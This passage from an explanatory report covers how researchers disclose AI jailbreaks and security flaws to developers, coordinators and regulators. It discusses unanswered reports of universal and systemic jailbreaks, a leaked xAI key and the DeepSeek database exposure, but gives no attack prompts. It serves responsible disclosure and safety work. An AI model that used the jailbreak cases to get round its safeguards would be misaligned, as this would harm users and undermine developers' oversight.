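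Another complaint, with weaker evidence, concerns Anthropic. AIM-Nelson (2026), in *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, claims that Anthropic gave no substantive answer for 94 days to a report of a universal jailbreak affecting several Claude models. The researcher says they reported it on 17 February 2026 and tried six Anthropic channels in all. On 27 February, one member of Anthropic's safeguards staff sent two template messages sixteen minutes apart. The first treated the report as feedback, and the second forwarded it to a security team. The researcher says that no substantive reply followed and that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April with the same flaw.

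This is one researcher's unverified account. The researcher has published records of the correspondence but will let only Anthropic and official bodies verify the technical findings, and Anthropic does not appear to have replied in public. The researcher also accuses Anthropic of missing its three-day target for acknowledgements, though that target may not apply to jailbreaks. The researcher says that modelbugbounty@anthropic.com never sent even an automated reply. If so, that is another reason to copy a jailbreak report to usersafety@anthropic.com.

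Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's in-product feedback, which sends no acknowledgement, so they had nothing to put in a timeline. Without a receipt or case number, a reporter would struggle to show later that Google had ignored a warning, and Google could not easily show the reporter that it had acted on one.

Developers do listen to people who have established contacts with them. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen to findings from FAR.AI, the testing organisation that Gleave runs, but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Most of the other reporters never got as far as having somebody read their report.

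### Why published cases can mislead

Published cases contain a higher share of failures than a random sample of reports would, because researchers have little reason to write about a report that got a polite reply and a fix within a week. They have more reason to write when a report goes unanswered, since they may be aggrieved and, after long enough, may feel a duty to warn users.

Developers' own records do little to correct this. OpenAI (2025) says in its policy on CVE identifiers that it generally won't reserve one for a problem on its own servers, and that the policy doesn't cover jailbreaks or other model-safety issues. The crawler flaw and the transcription bug were both on OpenAI's servers, so neither would normally get a CVE. Many successful fixes have no public record unless the reporter or OpenAI describes them.

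Published accounts can make a channel look much less reliable than it is. Suppose a channel receives 1,000 valid reports in a year and mishandles 20. If half of those 20 reporters publish their stories, but only 1% of the other 980 do, the public sees ten failures and roughly ten successes. The channel seems to fail half the time, although its true failure rate is 2%.

Confidentiality terms can hide failures as well as successes, so the real record isn't necessarily much better than the published one. Participants in the private bounties for biological jailbreaks generally can't publish their correspondence with the developer, however badly it goes. Uzonyi writes that after the fix, while OpenAI was still analysing the problem, it allowed him to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. If every reporter said only that much, the public would hear about rewards but never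 about reports that reviewers had wrongly closed.

These cases are better evidence of how a channel can fail than of how often it does. One well-documented case is enough to show that reviewers can close a report that is later rated critical. Calculating the failure rate would also require knowing how many reports were handled well.

### OpenAI's 409 rewarded reports

The best public evidence that an official channel works is the number of reports that OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty has rewarded. Fortune (2023) counted 14 vulnerabilities listed on Bugcrowd the day after OpenAI announced the programme. According to eWeek, the total had reached 209 by late March 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* put it at 409 a year later. OpenAI therefore rewarded about as many reports in that year as in the previous two.

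Many outsiders do get through. The faster pace is harder to interpret, because OpenAI raised its maximum reward fivefold in March 2025, which may have attracted more researchers, and releasing more products also creates more places for bugs. The total also doesn't show how OpenAI handles jailbreaks, since this bounty doesn't accept them.

The figure's main limitation is the missing count of submissions. OpenAI would have rewarded about 41% of reports if researchers had sent 1,000, but about 2% if they had sent 20,000.

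Even if the exact acceptance rate were known, a low rate could mean either that OpenAI rejects good reports or that it receives many bad ones, such as duplicates and unchecked output from automated scanners. Someone independent would have to re-examine a sample of the rejected reports to tell these apart.

### Statistics that would settle the question

A developer could answer most of these questions by publishing a few figures for each channel, including its email inboxes:

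- The number of reports received, by type, and the reasons for rejection.
- The time to the first human response, both for the typical report and for the slowest tenth. HackerOne expects programmes to aim for three business days. An average alone could hide a few reports that waited for months.
- The time from submission to triage, and from submission to a fix.
- The number of reports still open, and their age. If a developer averages only the reports it has closed, one that it ignores never affects the result.
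- The number of rejected reports that the developer later accepted, as happened with Uzonyi's.
- The time taken to fix jailbreaks in each model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish this, along with how common and how severe the jailbreaks are.

Bounty platforms already collect much of this information. HackerOne has analysed response data from nearly 100,000 reports for an index that scores how efficiently programmes respond. The time from submission to resolution affects the score most, and the time to first response affects it less. A programme could therefore score well and still leave reporters waiting for a first answer, so the separate figures are more useful than a combined score.

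Some response figures are public for individual programmes. HackerOne's *The Journey to 100% Responsive Programs* says researchers deserve to know how responsive a programme is before they start, and refers them to its response metrics. Anyone about to report a security flaw to Anthropic or SpaceXAI can look for these metrics on the company's HackerOne page. Google, Meta and Microsoft may publish further figures in their annual bounty reviews, at least for conventional bugs.

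No frontier developer appears to publish complete figures for its own reporting channels, and the figures are least complete for jailbreaks. Many jailbreak reports go to email addresses such as safety@x.ai and usersafety@anthropic.com, which bounty platforms' statistics don't cover. Developers could publish counts of these emails and their replies without revealing anything about the flaws.

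## Why a direct message to an employee is a weak route

A direct message to an employee can be useful, but it is a poor way to deliver a safety report. The company still has to check the report, rate it, assign it and fix the flaw, and none of that starts unless the employee decides to pass the report on. Reporters who have waited weeks for an answer from an official inbox may still consider this route, since many safety researchers at AI developers are easy to find through their papers and public accounts.

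### A message and a tracked report compared

The table assumes that the tracked report goes through a channel that works as the developer describes, such as a bounty program on HackerOne or Bugcrowd.

| | Direct message | Tracked report |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt and date | The time of sending, and sometimes a sign that the recipient opened it | A dated acknowledgement |
| Case number | None | Yes, and the reporter can quote it later |
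| Owner | Nobody, until the employee finds someone | A triager, then the team that has to fix the flaw |
| Cover when someone is away | None | Colleagues can see the same queue |
| Severity rating | One person's impression | A rating that the reporter can question |
| Safe harbour | Doubtful | Applies within the limits of the policy |
| Payment | None | Possible, if the programme pays |
| Secure handling | A copy on a personal account or phone | Restricted access, and encryption if the company offers a key |
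| Proof of notice | Shows that the reporter wrote to one person | Shows that the company received the report |

The biggest practical problem is that no one is assigned to handle a direct message. Someone has to act on each report in a queue, even if only to close it. Reviewers wrongly closed Uzonyi's report of a suspected leak from ChatGPT, but the record still existed, so they could reopen it later. If an employee reads a private message and does nothing, there is no report to reopen.

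A direct message also depends on one employee's circumstances. If she is on leave, the message goes unread until she returns. If she has changed jobs, the reporter may be sending a working jailbreak to someone at a competitor. End-to-end encryption stops the messaging app's operator from reading the message, but a copy is still stored on a phone that the AI developer doesn't control.

Someone who reports an issue by private message also risks losing legal protection and payment. The company could argue that its safe harbour doesn't apply to a person who ignored the official channel. Anthropic's security bounty pays only for the first report of a flaw, so a person who messages an employee on Monday and fills in the form on Friday could lose the reward to someone who filled it in on Wednesday.

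Proof that the company was notified matters if the reporter later publishes the finding or if the flaw hurts somebody. A screenshot of a direct message shows that the reporter contacted an employee. Whether that legally counts as notifying the company generally depends on whether handling such reports was part of that employee's job.

Some official channels are little better on several of these points. Barton-Cooper got only an automated response from safety@x.ai, and Google's in-product feedback sends no receipt. But a company that publishes an address for reports can't easily claim later that a report sent there went to the wrong place. Several employees can also share an official inbox.

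### What the employee faces

When a stranger messages a researcher at an AI developer on social media, claiming to have broken the company's model, the researcher can't tell whether the sender is a careful scientist, a crank, a journalist, a fraudster or someone hoping for a job. Finding out would mean opening the evidence, and a careful employee doesn't open files from strangers.

Suspicion of this kind can lead recipients to ignore valid reports. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) studied links in text messages that exposed personal data to anyone who had the link. The researchers reported the problem to 150 services, with steps to reproduce it and a video or other evidence, and 18 responded. When they telephoned some of the others, one provider said it had been "overwhelmed with the volume of scam bug reports" and had mistaken their email for another scam.

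An employee who believes the message may still be unable to do much. Someone who works on training data probably can't change a safety filter, set a severity rating or delay a release. They would first have to find the team responsible for the problem. The same researchers spent about 15 minutes on the phone explaining a flaw to a representative of a large American sporting-goods retailer, and then to a manager. Both promised to follow up, but the retailer never did, and the flaw remained.

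Even people whose work includes handling reports use a lot of discretion. For *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 24 people at web-hosting companies and web agencies about the vulnerability reports they receive. Most handled such reports routinely, but companies often let the individual operator decide what to do. Operators tended to leave a flaw alone if they thought the customer should fix it. An employee who gets a report through a private account has even more freedom to decide that it is someone else's responsibility.

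The employee also has no duty to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but that target applies only to reports sent through company channels, not to messages to employees' private accounts.

Company lawyers may also prefer that staff don't reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability keeps developers silent, and cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks might later help someone prove negligence. That fear would apply even more strongly to an informal reply that no lawyer has checked. As evidence that liability worries developers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though it later backed away from the bill. This is weak evidence about how OpenAI's staff treat messages from strangers, and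 it remains a guess that staff are told not to reply.

The safest way for an employee to help a stranger is to send them a link to the official channel. If the stranger already knows about that channel, the link doesn't help them, and they may have lost several days waiting for a reply.

### The leaked xAI key

In 2025, a warning to an employee of xAI (now SpaceXAI) apparently had no effect for two months. The employee, a member of the technical staff, had exposed a private access key in a GitHub repository. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that anyone who found the key could use xAI's models under the employee's identity. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed keys and passwords, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models. These included unreleased versions of Grok, and some seemed to have had extra training on data from SpaceX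 and Tesla.

The events ran as follows:

- 2 March: GitGuardian alerts the employee.
- Before the end of April: Philippe Caturegli, of the security consultancy Seralys, publicises the leak on LinkedIn. His post catches the attention of researchers at GitGuardian.
- 30 April: GitGuardian finds that the key still works and tells xAI's security team. xAI asks it to report the matter through the company's bounty programme on HackerOne.
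- A few hours later: the repository is gone from GitHub.

The employee owned the repository and could presumably have taken it down without asking anyone, a power that employees who hear about a jailbreak rarely have. Yet the key still worked 59 days after the alert, but the repository disappeared within hours of a message to the security team. xAI seems to have acted before the formal report went through HackerOne, so reaching the right team may have been enough.

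There are other explanations, though. GitGuardian alerts affected users automatically, so the March warning was probably a machine-written notice, which is easier to overlook than a personal message. xAI may also have reacted to Caturegli's post, which had made the leak public. Neither xAI nor the employee answered KrebsOnSecurity's questions, so nobody outside knows whether the employee saw the alert. Removing the repository also doesn't disable a copied key, and it is unclear whether xAI cancelled the leaked one.

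This case, like the other published failures, can't show how often such warnings fail. The share of GitGuardian's alerts that lead to a fix would be much better evidence.

### What silence means

*Make notifications great again*, a paper on warning people about vulnerable systems at scale, lists several ways a message can fail: the sender may be unable to identify the right recipient, and the recipient may distrust, overlook, ignore or misunderstand the message. An employee of an AI company who doesn't reply to a report may never have seen it, may have been the wrong person and not known whom to tell, may have judged the flaw minor, or may have passed the report on without replying. The right team has the report only in the last case, and the reporter can't tell from the silence which of these happened.

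It is possible to estimate how likely that case is, given some assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the employee sees the message, and a 50% chance that an employee who sees it passes it on to the right team. Suppose also that half of those who pass it on reply to the sender, and that 20% of those who see it but don't pass it on reply too, perhaps with a polite thank-you. Out of 1,000 such messages, this is what would happen:

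| What the employee did | Messages | Replied | Stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw it | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Saw it and passed it on | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| Saw it and did not pass it on | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 175 | 825 |

Of the 825 reporters who hear nothing, 125 have had their message passed on. The chance that the right team has the report, given silence, is therefore

0.125 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125 + 0.2) ≈ 15%.

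When a direct message is sent, the chance that it will become a report in the developer's system is 25%, and it falls somewhat if no reply comes. A reply raises the chance to about 71%, so about 29% of reporters who get one still have no report in the system. The reporter should therefore ask for a case number, or at least the name of the team that now has the report.

These percentages are invented, and the result depends on them. If employees see 80% of messages instead of half, the chance after silence rises from 15% to about 28%. If they see half but pass on 80% of those, it is about 26%. With both changes it is about 49%, so even a fairly optimistic reporter should treat silence as leaving no better than an even chance. If employees never reply to strangers, perhaps on legal advice, silence carries no information and the chance stays at 25%.

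Some evidence suggests that people can act on a warning without replying to it. For *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), Maass, Clement and Hollick warned 1,055 operators of German websites about sensitive files or server details that their sites exposed by mistake. Only 105 replied, but 48.9% fixed the problem within a month, compared with 4.3% of a group that received no warning. At least two-fifths of the operators who didn't reply had therefore fixed their sites.

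This is much more encouraging than 15%, but those operators ran the websites and could usually fix them without passing the message on. The researchers could also check each site from outside every night. Someone who reports a jailbreak can sometimes retest it, if the rules allow, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the company received the report.

### Writing to several people

If each message has a 25% chance of getting passed on, writing to five employees gives about a 76% chance that at least one passes the report on and about a 24% chance (0.75 to the fifth power) that nobody does. If none of them replies, the chance that nobody has passed it on rises to about 44%.

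This calculation assumes that the five employees act independently, and they probably don't. One spam filter may catch all the messages. All five may have the same instructions about messages from strangers, or may find the same vague description unconvincing. They may talk to each other, and each may assume that a colleague has dealt with the report.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that something blocks all five messages, and that otherwise each employee has a 71% chance of seeing the message. A single message still has about a 50% chance of being seen, as before, but the chance that none of the five employees passes the report on rises from 24% to 38%. If all five messages always had the same outcome, that chance would be 75%, the same as for a single message.

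More copies also create more chances for a leak. If each copy had a 2% chance of leaking through a forwarded message, a screenshot or a hacked account, five copies would have a combined chance of nearly 10%. The employees may also file separate internal reports, which a triager has to recognise as the same flaw. If they learn that they received identical messages, the sender looks more like a spammer. Leaving out the technical detail removes most of the danger of a leak but doesn't make the reporter more credible. After one or two attempts, a coordinator is a better choice than another employee.

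### Evidence from vulnerability notifications

There seems to be no study of how AI companies' staff respond to private messages. The closest evidence comes from research on warning website and network operators. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) uses "disclosure" for telling a vendor about a new flaw and "notification" for telling people who run affected systems about a known one. Disclosure needs a trusted channel because a leak would reveal something new, while notification usually means reaching hundreds or thousands of people about a weakness that attackers may already know. The difference is important here because reporting a new jailbreak is disclosure, and most of the experiments on contact channels concern notification.

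*Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing direct messages. The researchers first emailed the operators of more than 24,000 web domains about security problems. They then sampled those who had not reacted and tried to reach 364 of them in other ways. They randomly assigned each site to one channel and dropped sites that lacked that kind of contact.

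| Channel | Sites contacted | Opened the report | Fixed the problem after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 46 | 8 (17%) | 4 |
| Post | 67 | 10 (15%) | 6 |
| Social media | 91 | 12 (13%) | 4 |
| Web form | 69 | 8 (12%) | 5 |
| Email address found by hand | 91 | 0 | 0 |

Social media's large apparent lead over email may come from the choice of sites, all of which had already failed to react to emails. The new emails may have failed because of the same spam filters or distrust. The numbers are also small. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 8% to 22% for social media and about 9% to 31% for the phone, so the experiment can't rank the two. Stock and colleagues considered the responses too few for a meaningful comparison with their automated emails.

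The researchers sent their social media messages to the websites' own accounts, not to individual staff. On Facebook they could send a private message, but Twitter didn't allow private messages to accounts that weren't following the sender, so they posted a public request to get in touch by email. The result is better evidence for using social media to find a contact than for using it to send a report.

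The same study measured how many recipients dropped out at each step. The researchers emailed a group of 1,548 sites that exposed private code, and included an image that revealed when someone opened the email. At least 490 sites opened it, but only 129 of those (about a quarter) looked at the full report. Of those 129, 96 (about three-quarters) fixed the problem. These were bulk emails with a link, and a personal message might do better. Even so, the results suggest that the 50% assumptions in the worked example are not too pessimistic.

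Some of the reasons would apply to an AI company too. Stock and colleagues later wrote to 360 operators who had opened a report of a flaw in the blogging software WordPress but had not fixed it. Of the 15 who answered, three did not know about the earlier message, although someone at their site had opened the report. Another had forgotten it. A shared queue with case numbers is meant to prevent both problems.

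When the researchers asked operators how they would like to hear about flaws, 123 chose the technical contact in the domain's registration record and 115 chose an email address on the website. Social media, post and phone each got between 15 and 25 votes. Most of the answers came from people who had already read a report and fixed the problem, so the survey is weak evidence about those who are hardest to reach. It does suggest that people who act on reports prefer a published contact.

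Larger randomised experiments found that more formal messages did better. In the German study of exposed files, 59.0% of the operators who received a letter fixed the problem, compared with 40.0% of those who received an email. For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) wrote to thousands of German website owners about a privacy setting they had failed to turn on, varying the medium, the sender and the description of the problem. Among owners who received an email from computer scientists describing a privacy issue, 33.9% fixed it, compared with 76.3% of those who received the most successful letters, which came from a university law group and described a legal matter. Of the owners who received no message, 9.2% fixed it.

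The researchers didn't test private messages to employees, and German owners may trust letters more than people elsewhere do. But recipients could check who had sent a letter on university letterhead, and these letters described a problem that was clearly the recipient's responsibility. A stranger's social media message to an AI researcher often lacks both advantages.

A better channel can't make a company accept responsibility. Stivala and colleagues found that most of the hosting companies were reachable through established contacts, and concluded that the companies leave flaws unfixed mainly because their business interests differ from the researchers' goals. If a developer has decided that its disclosure programme should not handle jailbreaks, finding a sympathetic employee may get a report read without changing that decision.

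### The case for personal contacts

Some people who report flaws to AI developers give a good argument for messaging staff directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they had to approach contacts on the right teams to draw attention to their findings. Someone who has seen a serious report go unanswered may reasonably think advice to use the official channel is naive.

Their contacts, however, work on the relevant teams and know who is writing, which removes two of the main reasons a stranger on social media might ignore a message. If such a contact has a 95% chance of seeing a message and a 90% chance of passing it on, the report reaches the right team about 86% of the time, compared with 25% in the earlier example. These figures are also invented, but a report sent to a colleague is probably much more likely to reach the right team than one sent to a stranger.

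Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the wider research community doesn't have this option. A system that relies on personal contacts therefore favours well-connected reporters over those with the most serious findings. It may also hide the weakness of the official channel, because the people best placed to complain about it don't have to use it. Someone with a good contact should use it, but also file an official report so that the company has a lasting record.

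Personal contacts can also help people find the official route. Researchers who approached Longpre and colleagues about flaws affecting several developers mainly wanted this kind of help.

The best-known success for mass messaging involves the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million records, including chat histories and secret keys, open to anyone on the internet. According to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security* (2025), Wiz didn't know how to disclose the problem, so it sent its findings to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. DeepSeek locked the database within 30 minutes. Futurism, citing Wired, says DeepSeek locked it within an hour and that nobody there replied to Wiz.

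Wiz did message DeepSeek's staff, but it sent many emails at the same time, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows which one worked. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Anyone at DeepSeek with access to the system could check the claim almost immediately and stop the leak by closing off the database. DeepSeek was in the news worldwide that week, and the warning came from a professional security firm.

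Wiz took a risk by sending its findings so widely, since every recipient learned about a database full of private data before it was secure. The risk was probably worth taking because anybody could already find the leak and DeepSeek could close it at once. It would be reckless to share a universal jailbreak that widely, since a fix may take weeks.

Many reporters face the problem Wiz had. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for disclosure channels at 264 AI vendors and found none at 96 (36%). Someone reporting a flaw to one of those companies may have to start with an employee. The large frontier developers all have a route for security flaws, so the problem arises there mainly with jailbreaks.

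Some employees may also use their public profiles to invite reports, and Anthropic says it welcomes informal reports from the research community. An invitation makes it more likely that somebody will read the message, and the reporter needn't worry about intruding. But the reporter still doesn't get a case number or a guarantee that a colleague will handle the message while the employee is on holiday, and can't safely rely on an employee's social media post in place of the company's safe harbour. A reporter who accepts the invitation should still submit the full report through the official channel.

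### Two uses that hold up

A message to an employee works better for asking which channel to use, or for drawing attention to a report the company already has, than for delivering the report itself.

Stock and colleagues tested something close to the first use. One version of their email said only that they had found a security problem and asked who should receive the details. Among sites that exposed private code, 13.1% went on to get the report, compared with 9.0% to 12.2% for the versions that described the problem immediately. Among the WordPress sites it was 9.4%, compared with 5.0% to 7.7%. Holding back the details therefore didn't seem to put people off. It may have led to fewer fixes, because among the notified groups with exposed code, the one that received this version had the lowest share of fixes, at 20.4%, although the differences were small. If the right channel is already clear,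 a reporter should use it and skip the extra step.

A message that points to an existing report gives the employee even less to do, since they can forward the case number without judging the flaw or handling anything dangerous. A little evidence suggests that following up by another route helps. In *The Tragedy of Convenience*, researchers telephoned services that had neither answered their emails nor acted on them within 30 days. They reached four, and three acknowledged the problem.

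The message should be short, and the recipient should be able to check who sent it. Several people in Stock and colleagues' survey had suspected phishing, and some objected to the link in the email. Naming an institution whose website lists the sender is safer than including a link or an attachment. Dramatic descriptions of possible attacks don't reliably help. When they were added in the German study of exposed files, the share of recipients who fixed the problem barely changed for emails and fell from 64.3% to 51.9% for letters.

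The example below uses Tern, the invented company from the model report, and an invented researcher who has already filed a report about a more serious flaw:

> Hello Dr Varga,
>
> I'm Lena Brandt, a lecturer in linguistics at Northgate University. The university's staff directory lists my phone number and email address if you would like to check who I am.
>
> On 21 September I reported a safety problem in Marlow through the form on Tern's website. The case number is 4417. I received an automatic acknowledgement, but nobody has replied since. Could you tell me whether that form is the right place for problems with the model's behaviour, or pass the case number to the team that handles them?
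>
> I've left out the details on purpose, and there's no need to discuss them here.
>
> Thank you,
> Lena Brandt

If she had not yet found a channel, she could replace the middle paragraph with this:

> I think I've found a safety problem in Marlow, but I can't tell from Tern's website where to report it. Which form or address should I use for problems with the model's behaviour?

Neither version contains the prompt, the model's output, the names of affected users, a request for money or a threat to publish. If Dr Varga asks for details in the chat, Brandt should offer to send them through an official channel. If he gives her a new address, she should check that it appears on Tern's website or belongs to Tern's domain before sending anything, because an impostor could be running the account. If he says he will pass her message on, she should ask which team will receive it and keep a dated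 copy of his answer.

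## What to do when a report goes unanswered

Someone whose report goes unanswered can try eight steps. The early ones are quick, and only the last makes anything public.

| Step | Reason | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the scope and the address | The report may be in a retired mailbox, or with a team that doesn't accept this kind of flaw | Both are right, and the promised response time has passed |
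| 2. Follow up in the same thread | The evidence and the case number stay together | Five business days pass without an answer |
| 3. Ask the bounty platform to mediate | Its staff can contact the company's security team | The company misses the mediator's deadline, or the reporter isn't eligible |
| 4. Try the developer's second official channel | A different team may read it | Another five business days pass |
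| 5. Go to a coordinator | It has contacts at many companies and sets a publication date | It declines the case, or other companies still need telling |
| 6. Tell other affected vendors | They can protect their own users without waiting for the first developer | They have the report |
| 7. Inform a public authority | It may have legal powers that a reporter lacks | It has the report, or the finding is outside its remit |
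| 8. Publish | Users learn of the risk, and the developer has a reason to answer | |

This order suits a flaw that nobody is exploiting. Steps 6 and 7 can come much earlier. Reporters should tell other vendors as soon as they know those vendors' products are affected, and tell an authority as soon as somebody gets hurt. Anyone who has signed a non-disclosure agreement should reread it before step 5, because it may forbid that step and all later ones.

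### While the report is still with the developer

A follow-up only needs to ask for the status and offer more information. Bugcrowd recommends sending one if a report has had no reply by the seventh business day. It asks people not to write every day or two, since each message takes time away from checking reports. If the reporter has learned something new, such as that the flaw also affects a newer version, the follow-up can include it.

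Under HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, reporters can request mediation if a comment gets no response within five business days. HackerOne then emails the company's security team and asks it to try to resolve the matter within three business days, according to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*. Reporters can also request mediation after a week without updates, or when the programme misses a response time it promised. HackerOne tells its customers in *Navigating Hacker Mediations* that most mediations happen because reporters don't get responses.

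Many people who need mediation can't use it. HackerOne offers it only to those with a positive "signal", its score for the quality of a person's past reports, which probably excludes anyone reporting for the first time. HackerOne can do less when a programme triages its own reports, and it won't mediate over a report that closed more than three months ago. Researchers interviewed by TechTarget described the process as deeply flawed. Requesting mediation takes little effort, but a reporter with a serious finding shouldn't wait long for a result.

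Bugcrowd lets reporters formally request an answer from its own staff or from the company, up to twice per report (Bugcrowd's *Request a Response*). The feature works only for reports that somebody has already classified, including those closed as "Not Reproducible", as Uzonyi's was. If no one has looked at a report, the reporter has to comment on it and then email Bugcrowd's support team.

HackerOne also tells reporters not to contact a programme's staff outside the platform, so the short message to an employee, like the one to Dr Varga, is better suited to reports made by email or through a company's own form. Someone who reported through HackerOne is safer writing to an address the developer publishes for questions about its bounty, such as bugbounty@anthropic.com.

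If a report goes unanswered, the reporter can write to a second official channel at the developer. This may be another address for the same kind of finding, or the security contact if nobody replies from the safety inbox. The new message should give the date and case number of the original report and ask who is responsible for it. Otherwise a triager may close the new message as a duplicate of a report that nobody is reading.

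### How CERT/CC takes a case

CERT/CC coordinates reports about any vendor's products, but usually wants the reporter to have contacted the vendor first. The reporter submits the case through its Vulnerability Reporting Form. CERT/CC typically responds within 24 to 48 hours, although it may need longer to decide whether to accept the case. If it accepts, it contacts the vendors and works with them on a fix. It gives them the reporter's name unless the reporter asks it not to.

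Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It adopted this rule in October 2000. Its instructions for reporters count the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so the exact date can differ by a few days. CERT/CC considers 45 days already a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a standard or to a core part of an operating system. It tries to tell vendors its plans beforehand.

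CERT/CC turns down many requests, sometimes only because it lacks the time. It generally declines a report if the severity score is low, the evidence is weak, or the reporter only wants a CVE identifier or a publisher. Even a dangerous jailbreak may score low, because CERT/CC uses CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities, which rates the same kinds of damage that the CVE definition covers. A reporter has a better chance with a flaw that affects several vendors, because no single developer can coordinate the response.

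Reporting a jailbreak to CERT/CC also risks exposing the prompt to more people. CERT/CC gives low priority to reports without a proof of concept, so the reporter will probably have to send the prompt. Before publication, CERT/CC may share information with trusted outside experts, its sponsors and vendors whose products aren't vulnerable, if they can contribute to a solution. If the jailbreak is dangerous, it is reasonable to describe the flaw first and send the prompt only after asking who will see it.

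CERT/CC has already handled a jailbreak case involving most of the large developers, which it documented in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025). It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, 50 days after notifying the first five companies but only 17 days after notifying X.

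DeepSeek was the only vendor with a statement in the note. In its reply, dated 27 March, it called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving its protections. For each of the other six vendors, CERT/CC wrote that it had received no statement. But it also wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Some vendors may have answered privately, or made changes without answering, but CERT/CC did not identify them in the note.

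CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks, taken alone, as low severity but still took the case, noting that the risk was higher because they affected so many systems. The reporters got a dated public record that seven companies had received a warning. Six of those companies gave no public explanation, and CERT/CC can't require one.

### Telling the other vendors

It can be hard to work out who else needs a warning. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that companies build general-purpose models into their products, often without the public knowing, so nobody has a full list of those affected. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to even a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

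FLARE-AI's routing is meant to reduce this to one form. It turns the reporter's answers into a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so other software can process it. If the reporter tags a model as affected, FLARE-AI adds the model's developer to a list of suggested recipients, along with relevant coordinators and incident databases. The reporter edits the list and downloads the report. In Longpre and colleagues' full design, FLARE-AI then sends the report to everyone on the list, by email or through a direct connection to the recipient's system. By default it keeps no copy.

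The public demo, released on 1 July 2026, did much less. Zhu and colleagues wrote at the launch that it delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them, but did not name them. For all the others, it produced the list of recipients and a report to download. Carnegie Mellon University has since named one working connection, to VINCE, CERT/CC's case management system. CERT/CC and the SEI's AI Security Incident Response Team review the reports it receives and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Neither announcement names a developer that receives reports directly.

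Someone who uses FLARE-AI should check which recipients got the report and send the downloaded file to the rest through those recipients' own channels. The suggested list of recipients can include incident databases that publish what they receive, so a reporter should remove those while the flaw is unfixed.

### Public authorities

Laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to report to the government. They do much less to help outsiders report, and a flaw that has harmed nobody may not fit any of the public reporting routes.

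California accepts reports of critical safety incidents from both frontier developers and the public. Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public don't have to report incidents, but they can do so confidentially through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Their report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

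The office must review reports from developers but only "may review" those from anyone else, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but the reporting section doesn't give it the power to order a fix. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the yearly summaries that start in 2027 will be anonymised, so an outsider may never learn what came of a report.

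Most problems described in unanswered reports, such as a jailbreak that nobody has used, would not qualify as critical safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

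The European Union has stronger powers, but its complaint routes are more restricted. Articles 53 to 55 of its AI Act set the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. An ignored jailbreak report would most likely concern these duties, which cover serious incidents, cybersecurity and, for the most advanced models, the reduction of systemic risks. Only a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model, can complain about a breach of these duties through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

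Everyone else can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which sends complaints about AI systems to the Commission's AI Office. The tool covers only systems that the office supervises directly. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, these are mainly systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT appears to be in the first group. The complaint has to name the country where the incident occurred and describe an infringement of the Act, so evidence of a flaw is not enough. Complainants receive a reference number but can't remain anonymous. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* allows anonymous reports, but it is for people with a professional connection to a provider.

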